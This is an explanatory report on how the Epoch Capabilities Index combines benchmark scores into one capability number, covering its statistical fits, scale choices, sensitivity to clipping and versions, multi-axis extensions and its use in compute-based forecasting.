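Few models have scores on most of the benchmarks. The original paper's dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs (19%). When two models share no benchmark, the index links them through other models and benchmarks.

Take an invented example in which every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. An easy test has a known difficulty of 130.

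1. Model A scores 88% on the easy test. The odds are 7.3 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.0, so A is 2.0/0.1 = 20 points above the test's difficulty, at about 150.
2. Model A also takes a hard test and scores 27%. The logarithm of these odds is −1.0, so A is 10 points below the hard test, which must have a difficulty of about 160.
3. Model B has taken only the hard test and scores 50%, so B is at about 160.

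Based on the hard test, the calculation puts B 10 points above A and 30 points above the difficulty of an easy test that B never took. B's predicted score on the easy test is therefore σ(0.1 × 30), or 95%.

Errors pass along the same chain. If A had scored 32% on the hard test by luck, the test's estimated difficulty would be 157.5, and B's estimated capability would drop by 2.5 points even though B's own result had not changed. In the real index, many models link each pair of tests, so one lucky result has less effect. The estimates also depend on the slopes. With A's original score but a slope of 0.2 on the hard test, B's estimated capability would be 155. The slopes are themselves estimated from the data. Once the other scores have placed two models 10 points apart, the difference between their results on a test shows how steep its curve is.

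The links between benchmarks come from models with scores on more than one of them. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting, which Epoch AI lists with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on the competition problems of OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. This pair of scores is some evidence that FrontierMath is harder, and pairs from a few dozen models allow a decent estimate of how much harder.

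Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines capability and difficulty in terms of each other. A model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. A computer can solve for all the unknowns at once because the scores provide more equations than there are unknowns. The original dataset had 1,324 scores for 253 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two values that the researchers could choose freely.

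The index avoids saturation only while people keep building harder benchmarks and enough models get middling scores on both old and new ones, although the same announcement calls it "saturation-proof". If no chain of models connected two groups of benchmarks, the data would not show how much harder one group was than the other.

Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks partly by judgement. According to its *FAQ*, it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it added older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty. Each benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes. The scores come from Epoch AI's own evaluations, independent leaderboards and the developers of the models. Developers may publish only their best results, and the first two sources reduce this bias because they report results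 whether they are good or bad.

### An arbitrary scale and two reference models

In the invented example, model A was at 150, the hard test was at 160 and the slope was 0.1. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty moves A to 1,150 and the test to 1,160. The gap is still 10 points, so the expected score is still 27%. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope makes the gap 20 points and the slope 0.05, which again gives 27%. Since neither change affects any prediction, benchmark data can't determine where the scale's zero should be or how big a point is.

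Someone has to choose both. In their original fit, Ho and colleagues used one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that raw scale GPT-5 scored 2.65, a number that means little to anyone. For the published index, Epoch AI uses two well-known models instead and converts the raw scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

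ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw score − raw score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (raw score of GPT-5 − raw score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The scale needs two reference models because one would fix its position but not the size of a point. ECI has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so it makes no sense to call a model with 165 points 10% more capable than one with 150. Differences can be compared, however. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Within the formula, the two gains are equivalent by construction because both multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor.

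Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 also means that the further a model is above GPT-5, the more its score depends on the measured gap between those two older models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new results lowered GPT-5's raw score enough to bring the two reference models 5% closer together, and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition. Fable 5.2 would rise to 130 + 44/0.95, or about 176, without any new results of its own.

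### The original least-squares fit

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adds up the squared errors. It then adjusts the values to make this total as small as possible. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data. The calculation takes a few seconds.

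The S-shaped curve fits the benchmark scores reasonably well. Its mean squared error is 0.0098, so a typical prediction is about ten percentage points off. When the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the error was nearly the same, at 0.0095. Benchmark scores alone therefore give little reason to prefer one shape over the other, even though the two can give different results for a model whose scores are nearly all close to the top.

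Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When a test is new, most models score close to zero, where the curve is flat, so we can tell only that the test is very hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests. The estimate can improve once stronger models get a fair share of the answers right, and this revision can change the scores of every model that took the test.

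The paper's error bars were also makeshift. The researchers set each one by moving a model's capability away from its best-fit value until the total error had grown by 5%. That threshold isn't tied to a probability, so a reader could not tell whether the true value had a 50% or a 99% chance of being inside the bar.

Epoch AI still uses least squares to calculate separate scores for particular fields. The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, takes the difficulties and slopes from the general index and chooses the capabilities that minimise squared error plus a small penalty.

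### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced its procedure for calculating the general index with a Bayesian model but kept the same equation for the expected score. It made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to values that make the observed data likely. The result is a range of plausible values with a probability attached, rather than the single best value that least squares gives.

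The priors for capability and difficulty are uninformative, with every value from −50 to 50 on a raw scale equally plausible. The priors for slopes are more restrictive. The model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary, so a benchmark with only a few scores is unlikely to get an extreme slope. It handles the noise in each benchmark the same way.

The noise describes how far actual scores scatter around the expected one. Epoch AI represents it with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range between 0 and 1, so the model never considers a score of 104% possible. The standard deviation of a score is

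2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

A noise value of 0.1 corresponds to 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Least squares instead gives an error of 10 percentage points the same weight anywhere on the curve.

This assumption about noise affects how precisely a score locates a model on the ECI scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the precision also depends on the benchmark's slope and difficulty. The table gives the approximate standard error, in ECI points, of an estimate from a single score on an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a noise value of 0.1. Each figure is the scatter in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point.

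| Expected score | Same scatter everywhere, as in least squares | Scatter that shrinks near 0% and 100%, as in the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 7 |
| 99% | 101 | 20 |

Mid-range scores influence both methods' estimates the most. But the Bayesian model gives near-perfect scores much more weight than least squares does, so small errors in those scores affect its estimates more.

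Calculating the probabilities exactly would be impractical with so many unknowns, so a computer draws a large sample of plausible solutions. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise values. A pilot run makes the sampling more efficient, and the main run then makes four independent series of 1,000 draws. Epoch AI rescales every draw so that the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are at 130 and 150. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The reference models have no interval because their values are the same in every draw.

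The four series should agree, and Epoch AI reruns the calculation with more draws if they don't. This precaution is worthwhile because separate runs can settle on different solutions. The outside project *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extended an earlier Bayesian version of the index to several kinds of ability and to human test-takers. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved some of its forecast dates by a few months to years.

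The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it scores higher. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the formula is correct, including its premise that one number can describe a model's capability. If that premise fits a particular pair of models poorly, 99% is too high.

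The revision hardly changed the scores. Those of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, and Bogaart and colleagues found no notable change for any frontier model.

The original paper also required a model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, whereas the Bayesian version requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, which puts different benchmarks on a common range. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The stricter rule makes sense because a model that scores 99% on every test could have almost any capability above the level those tests measure. However, an extremely strong new model could fail to qualify until there are enough difficult tests.

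### The treatment of perfect scores

The beta distribution's curve can fall to zero or rise to infinity at exactly 0 or 1, so the calculation breaks down if a model gets every question right. Epoch AI therefore raises scores below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers scores above 0.999 to 0.999.

The limit of 0.999 is a convention that affects the results. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* on 17 November, within days of the new method's announcement.

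A calculation for one invented benchmark shows why the limit matters. The test has 50 questions, and its difficulty, slope (0.1) and noise (0.1) are all known. The last column gives the capability that makes the observed score most likely under the beta distribution.

| Correct answers | Score used in the calculation | Best estimate of capability, in points above the test's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
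| 48 of 50 | 0.96 | 28 |
| 49 of 50 | 0.98 | 33 |
| 50 of 50, clipped at 0.99 | 0.99 | 36 |
| 50 of 50, clipped at 0.999 | 0.999 | 44 |
| 50 of 50, clipped at 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 49 |

With the limit at 0.999, the 49th correct answer raises the estimate by 5 points and the 50th raises it by 12. Moving the limit from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes the estimate by 13 points, even though the model's answers are the same. Under least squares, the same move changes the score by one percentage point, which would usually have little effect on the fit.

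These figures exaggerate what would happen to a published ECI. A model in the index has at least four middling scores, which make its estimate more precise and limit how far a perfect score can move it. The full calculation can also respond to a perfect score by changing the benchmark's difficulty, slope or noise, so other models' scores may shift too. Still, the strongest models, which forecasters care about most, get perfect scores most often.

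A fixed limit also treats 20 correct answers out of 20 the same as 500 out of 500, although the second is much stronger evidence of near-perfect ability. A limit that depended on the number of questions would be easier to justify. Until the index uses one, recalculating it with a few different limits would be prudent before drawing strong conclusions from a gap of a point or two between leading models.

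### Converting the paper's raw scores into ECI points

Several results that forecasters use, including the relationship between capability and training compute in Ho and colleagues' paper, are in the paper's raw units. The reference models provide an exchange rate. In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The index puts these models 20 points apart, so

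20 ECI points ≈ 2.65 − 1.81 = 0.84 raw units

and one raw unit is about 24 ECI points.

This figure is rough. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, scores 1.97 in the paper. If that version is the reference, the gap to GPT-5 is 0.68 units and one raw unit is about 29 points. The figure is also uncertain because the index originally assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting, while the paper's score of 2.65 is for the high setting.

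As a check against other models, the table converts the paper's raw scores for three OpenAI models at both rates and compares the results with Epoch AI's published ECI scores.

| Model | Raw score in the paper | Converted, June version as reference | Converted, October version as reference | Published ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 135.6 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) |
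| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 139.1 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 145.9 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |

The June version has smaller errors than the October version for o1 and o3, and a slightly larger one for o1-mini. Its largest error is 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the October version, so 24 points per unit is the better choice. But three models are too few to be sure, and the published scores come from a later dataset.

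Time horizons give a weaker check. In the paper's fit, a model's time horizon doubles with every 0.19 raw units, or 4.5 ECI points at the first exchange rate and 5.5 at the second. Epoch AI says a doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points when it launched the index, which is halfway between the two.

The conversion factor of 24 applies only to the raw scale of the original paper. The Bayesian model uses a different raw scale, on which the difficulties of all benchmarks sum to zero and their slopes have a geometric mean of 1, so multiplying its raw scores by 24 gives meaningless numbers.

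### Comparing scores from different versions

The procedure estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so any new result can change every score. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data, and that it may revisit the reference points as it adds models and benchmarks.

The shifts are sometimes large enough to affect comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by the time of the November brief. A reader who compared the earlier Astra score with the brief's 174 for Fable 5.2 would think the newer model was 8 points ahead, but the gap within the brief is 5.

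Changes in method add to the problem. Before the Bayesian revision, Epoch also changed how the index handles models that can run at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, the index now uses each model's best result across settings instead of scoring each setting separately. A model's new score may therefore be higher than any of its old ones.

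Other organisations also calculate their own versions of the index. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's internal version, more than 5 points above its score on Epoch AI's.

Mixing scores from different versions of the index can distort a forecast. In the earlier example, revenue grew tenfold with every 15 ECI points. At that rate, a mismatch of 3 points between the scores used to fit the curve and the score entered into it changes the revenue forecast by a factor of 10^(3/15), or about 1.6. A mismatch of 5.4 points, the gap between the two scores for Fable 5.2, changes it by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster should take all the scores from one version of the index, record its date, and refit the curve after switching versions.

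## What a single capability score leaves out

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability score, so a model that beats another on a coding test should also beat it on a test of image understanding, apart from noise. Real models don't behave like that, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed a single number to find out whether the simplest way of combining benchmarks would give informative results. The assumption's effect on a forecast depends on how often models rank differently on different tests, and on whether they do so in the skills that matter for the outcome being forecast.

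### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* measures how closely benchmarks agree using rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark therefore typically predicts the order of models on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from its own.

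Some of this agreement only reflects the passage of time. METR's time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can more easily differ from those of other tests. A correlation of 0.73 across several years could be much lower among the models on sale in a given month. A single score is therefore tolerable for a forecast that spans years but a poor basis for choosing between two current models.

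Ho and colleagues compared the scores their fitted formula predicts with the actual ones. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on the average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts, because the dataset had only about seven scores per model, and each score therefore had a fair amount of influence on the capability estimate used to predict it. Predicting scores left out of the fit would be a harder test.

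*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also looked for a general factor, using different data, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper interprets this both as evidence of a general capability and as a sign of a fault in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that the tests were not diverse enough to reveal the structure of models' abilities. The conflict may be smaller than it sounds. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning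 and 0.43 with language modelling, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at the others. The three-factor model also fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to their small sample.

### A second component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for what the general factor misses. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. He included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. He filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar cases, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

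The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks much like ECI. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the rest were consistent with noise. Seven benchmarks make up over 80% of the second component.

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | 0.42 |
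| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict the motion of objects in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues summarise the profile as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, although the largest positive weights are on operating computers and working through long tasks rather than on writing code.

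The ECI formula's errors show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, it predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, where models identify where a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things.

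Burnham offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

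Burnham thinks the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether an unusual skill that nobody had trained for rises with the general factor, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

A forecast based on ECI depends on whether AI skills improve together or separately. If they improve separately, broad gains in ECI will continue only while developers can afford to improve each skill. A skill that no customer or benchmark rewards could also fall far behind without affecting the index.

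### Adding human test-takers

The single-number assumption fails much more clearly when people take the same tests as models. Most people get nearly everything right on VPCT and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but score near chance on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the other two. Under the ECI formula, a person or model with higher capability should do better on all three.

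To fit a one-number version, the outside project that extended the Bayesian index to human test-takers left out eight benchmarks that are easy for humans. Its researchers then gave each test-taker, whether an AI model or one of nine groups of humans, four abilities instead of one, and gave each benchmark four positive weights for how much each ability counts. The same S-shaped curve as before converts the weighted sum of abilities, compared with the benchmark's difficulty, into a predicted score, except that the curve's lowest value is now the score expected from guessing.

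In this design, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. That version matters because many jobs probably work that way. For example, a programmer's skill at writing code can't make up for misreading every request.

Scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker, so many arrangements of the four abilities fitted them equally well. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first ranks some human groups by assuming that an expert in a field is at least as good as a skilled generalist in every ability, and that a committee is at least as good as its members. The second favors estimates that place each new release in a model family above the previous one. Repeated runs produced different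 sets of abilities without both assumptions, and runs of a version with three abilities still disagreed when both were included.

The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them. The last column gives the results that most of the runs produced at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
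| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below humans, but no frontier model has taken the defining tests |

On the hardest part of GPQA, a science test, the best model scored 95%, experts 81% and skilled generalists 22%, which is worse than guessing. These results need careful interpretation because, as the researchers note, scores on such tests depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do research.

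The human comparisons are also unstable. Four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which had the same axes and fitted the scores equally well. It placed the human groups, on average, 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence, while the frontier models hardly moved. In those runs, the best models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence and will soon pass every human group on agentic work. The human positions on the agentic axis depend on a handful of measurements.

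The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a one-number model did. But the comparison included the human groups and the tests that humans find easy, where a single number does worst, so it doesn't show how much the extra axes would help in comparing only AI models.

### Scores for particular fields

Epoch AI's more modest remedy is to score single fields, such as mathematics or software engineering, separately, using the same difficulties and slopes as the general index. Epoch AI explains that a model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere.

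According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI in September 2026, at 166, and a record Math-ECI of 170. But it scored 164 for software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a general ECI of only 164. That three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

The Claude profile that Burnham noticed has partly persisted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the software engineering advantage in most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had Math-ECI scores within one point of their general scores.

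These scores can be noisy because a model needs only two benchmarks in a field with results between 5% and 95% to get one. They also can't show which field is improving fastest, because Epoch AI fixes the two reference models at 130 and 150 in every field. Even if mathematics had advanced twice as far as software engineering between those models, both scores would have risen by 20 points. The scores would still show a sudden jump by one model or by one developer's models.

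The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI fits a separate version with 34 additional benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that an earlier version, with about fifteen, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the top of the older tests.

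Even a score for one field combines different skills. Most of these tests measure whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI found much less evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding weaknesses. In the heavily audited curl library, for example, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

### What the index inherits from its tests

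Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 in its overview of the index. At least eight are mathematics tests, and only two concern cybersecurity. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own selection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning and fell far short of covering all economically useful work. Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, and Bogaart and colleagues report that seven of those added around July 2026 feed into the index. Readers can also build their own version of the index on Epoch AI's website by choosing which benchmarks to include. The list now includes METR's time horizons, so any match between ECI and time horizon is partly due to one being an input to the other.

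The index also gives a benchmark about double weight if someone splits it in two. Epoch AI prevents one obvious case of double counting by using only the corrected version of a FrontierMath benchmark when a model has been tested on both the old and corrected versions. A general fix would need results for individual questions, which Ho and colleagues recommend collecting. BenchMIRT, a method built by the research institute Ai2, uses such results to infer several capabilities from which questions each model gets right.

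Some benchmark questions are wrong. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the main part of the original FrontierMath at 43%, so it treats 57% as a perfect score and adjusts a raw score of 40% to 70%. It makes a similar correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes ECI overestimate those models' general capability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the capability gap between open and closed models is wider than the gap in their ECI scores. The original dataset left out systems heavily tuned for one benchmark, such as the many special-purpose agents for SWE-bench Verified, but this doesn't correct the score of a general model whose training data resembled the tests.

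Selective reporting is a smaller worry for recent models. Epoch AI takes 14 of the 59 benchmarks from developers' own reports, and most of those are tests, such as GSM8K, that frontier models saturated long ago.

Prompts, settings and tools can change a score without any change in the model. In an Epoch AI study reported by The Decoder, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference corresponds to 3.4 ECI points. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps) moved the score by up to 11 percentage points.

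Epoch AI runs its own tests with each model's default settings and no additional instructions, and publishes the records. The index uses each model's best score across settings. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do at its best, but a model that people have run at many settings has more chances at a lucky result.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not account for price or speed. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. A customer deciding whether to replace a worker or a cheaper model with Astra would care about that price difference at least as much as about a few ECI points.

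### Outcomes that depend on one skill

The same release shows how a general score can miss an important change. GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, but made significant gains on the firm's index for coding agents. Someone forecasting programmers' productivity from the general index would have expected no change. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Astra's "hallucination rate", a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance, fell from 92% to 51%. ECI, which uses a different mix of tests, put Astra four points above Sol, so whether the general score changed depends on which index is used.

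A forecast based on a general score can be too low when the outcome depends on one skill that improves faster than the rest. Suppose an index averages ten equally informative tests, two of them in coding, and a new model is 10 points better at coding and no better at anything else. Its general score rises by 2 points. If an outcome has grown tenfold with every 15 points, a forecaster using the general score expects it to grow by a factor of 1.4. If the outcome depends on coding alone, it grows by a factor of 4.6.

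If an outcome depends on coding ability, the error of forecasting it from general ability is hard to detect in past data. While developers improve all skills together, coding ability and general ability rise together, so an outcome curve fits equally well against either. The two forecasts diverge only when one skill improves faster than the others.

Replacing the general ECI with the software engineering score only partly solves the problem. The score can correct for a model that is unusually good or bad at coding for its time, but it can't show whether coding as a whole is advancing faster than other capabilities, because Epoch AI has scaled it to rise at the general pace. Measuring that would require fitting a separate index to coding tests, without using difficulty estimates from the general index, and there may be too few coding tests to do it well.

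## Why ECI is treated as a straight line in log effective compute

Forecasters who use ECI as a rough measure of general capability need to predict how fast it will rise. The causes of that rise, such as chips and better methods, come in different units, so forecasters usually combine them into effective compute. Most forecasters assume that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, which makes ECI a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute.

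This assumption rests on two premises. The first is that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when a developer scales up the training run without changing the recipe (the algorithms and data). The second is that a better recipe works like extra compute, so a recipe that is three times as efficient has the same effect as three times as many FLOP at any training scale.

### The argument in symbols

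Ho and colleagues write the relationship as

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The constant b measures the quality of the recipe.

If a better recipe raises b by some amount Δb and leaves k unchanged, the whole line moves up by Δb. A developer with the old recipe could have gained the same amount by multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k), since k × ln(exp(Δb/k)) = Δb. This factor is the compute efficiency gain. Writing it as A, and the quality of the old recipe as b₀, gives

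C = k × ln F + k × ln A + b₀ = k × ln(A × F) + b₀

A × F is effective compute, so capability is a straight line in its logarithm. The derivation assumes that k is the same for both recipes. If k differs, capability no longer depends only on the product A × F.

If the premise about a fixed recipe holds, each tenfold increase in compute should multiply the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, because the ECI formula turns equal steps in capability into equal multiples of those odds. Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 9 ECI points and that a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A model that scores 50% would score 71% with ten times the compute, 86% with a hundred times and 94% with a thousand times. The raw score can't follow a straight line because it levels off near 100%. Epoch AI's newsletter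 essay likewise treats a straight line as reasonable for ECI or the logarithm of time horizon but not for benchmark performance.

The case for a straight line is empirical, because scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text but not how better prediction affects its odds of solving a problem. Ho and colleagues cite work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who reduced benchmark results to a few underlying abilities and found that these rose with the logarithm of compute within certain model families. Whitfill and colleagues found that the logarithm of time horizon followed a roughly straight line in two families, with some flattening at the top.

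### Estimating the slope from the Llama models

Frontier developers have used more compute and better recipes over time. A line fitted to all their models would overstate the effect of compute, because some of the gains came from better recipes. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a recipe. They had enough data for three families: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

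They then used this k to calculate b for other models by subtracting k × ln F from each model's capability. Among frontier models that were not distilled from larger ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Repeating the calculation with each family's own k gives quite different answers.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
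|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

If k is smaller, compute explains less of the observed progress and better recipes explain more. Matching a given recipe improvement also takes more compute. Both effects raise the estimated efficiency gain, and because that gain is exponential in Δb/k, fairly modest differences in k produce the overall range of 1- to 50-fold.

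The upper end of that range comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of its low slope but couldn't explain it, since as far as they knew Meta had not distilled the smaller models. They kept the family because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be between 4- and 5-fold. Allowing distilled models let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which had a k of 0.15 and hardly changed the average.

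The same numbers can be used to split recent progress between better recipes and more compute. In the paper's raw units, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year. Better recipes account for 0.297 of this, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. With a k of 0.168, that means compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, cites similar growth in training compute of 4- to 5-fold a year. The agreement suggests that the models in the sample were typical in their compute growth, but it does not confirm k, because any other value would have split the same total differently.

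Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a number that forecasters apply to the whole industry. None of them was a reasoning model, although every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and the paper's publication was. The families also differ from successive frontier models in how they use extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 models of different sizes on the same text, so the extra compute went entirely into larger networks. Frontier developers have probably increased both network size and the amount of training text.

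### The AI Futures Project's conversion rule

The AI Futures Project avoids estimating k from model families. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August 2026, defines ECI as the one linear function of log effective compute that meets two conditions. Today's effective compute must correspond to today's ECI, which was 161, and the current growth rate of effective compute must correspond to the current growth rate of ECI, which was 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing by g orders of magnitude a year, the rule is

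ECI = 161 + (15/g) × log₁₀(effective compute / today's effective compute)

For example, if g is 1.6, each order of magnitude adds 9.4 points. A model with 100 times today's effective compute would have an ECI of about 180, and developers would reach it in 15 months at the current pace. Both conditions need updating as models improve.

A linear conversion loses no information, so the project can show its forecasts on either scale. It now shows ECI by default because effective compute depends on a capability measure anyway and training compute is hard to summarize in one number. ECI also lets visitors compare a forecast with the published scores of models they know.

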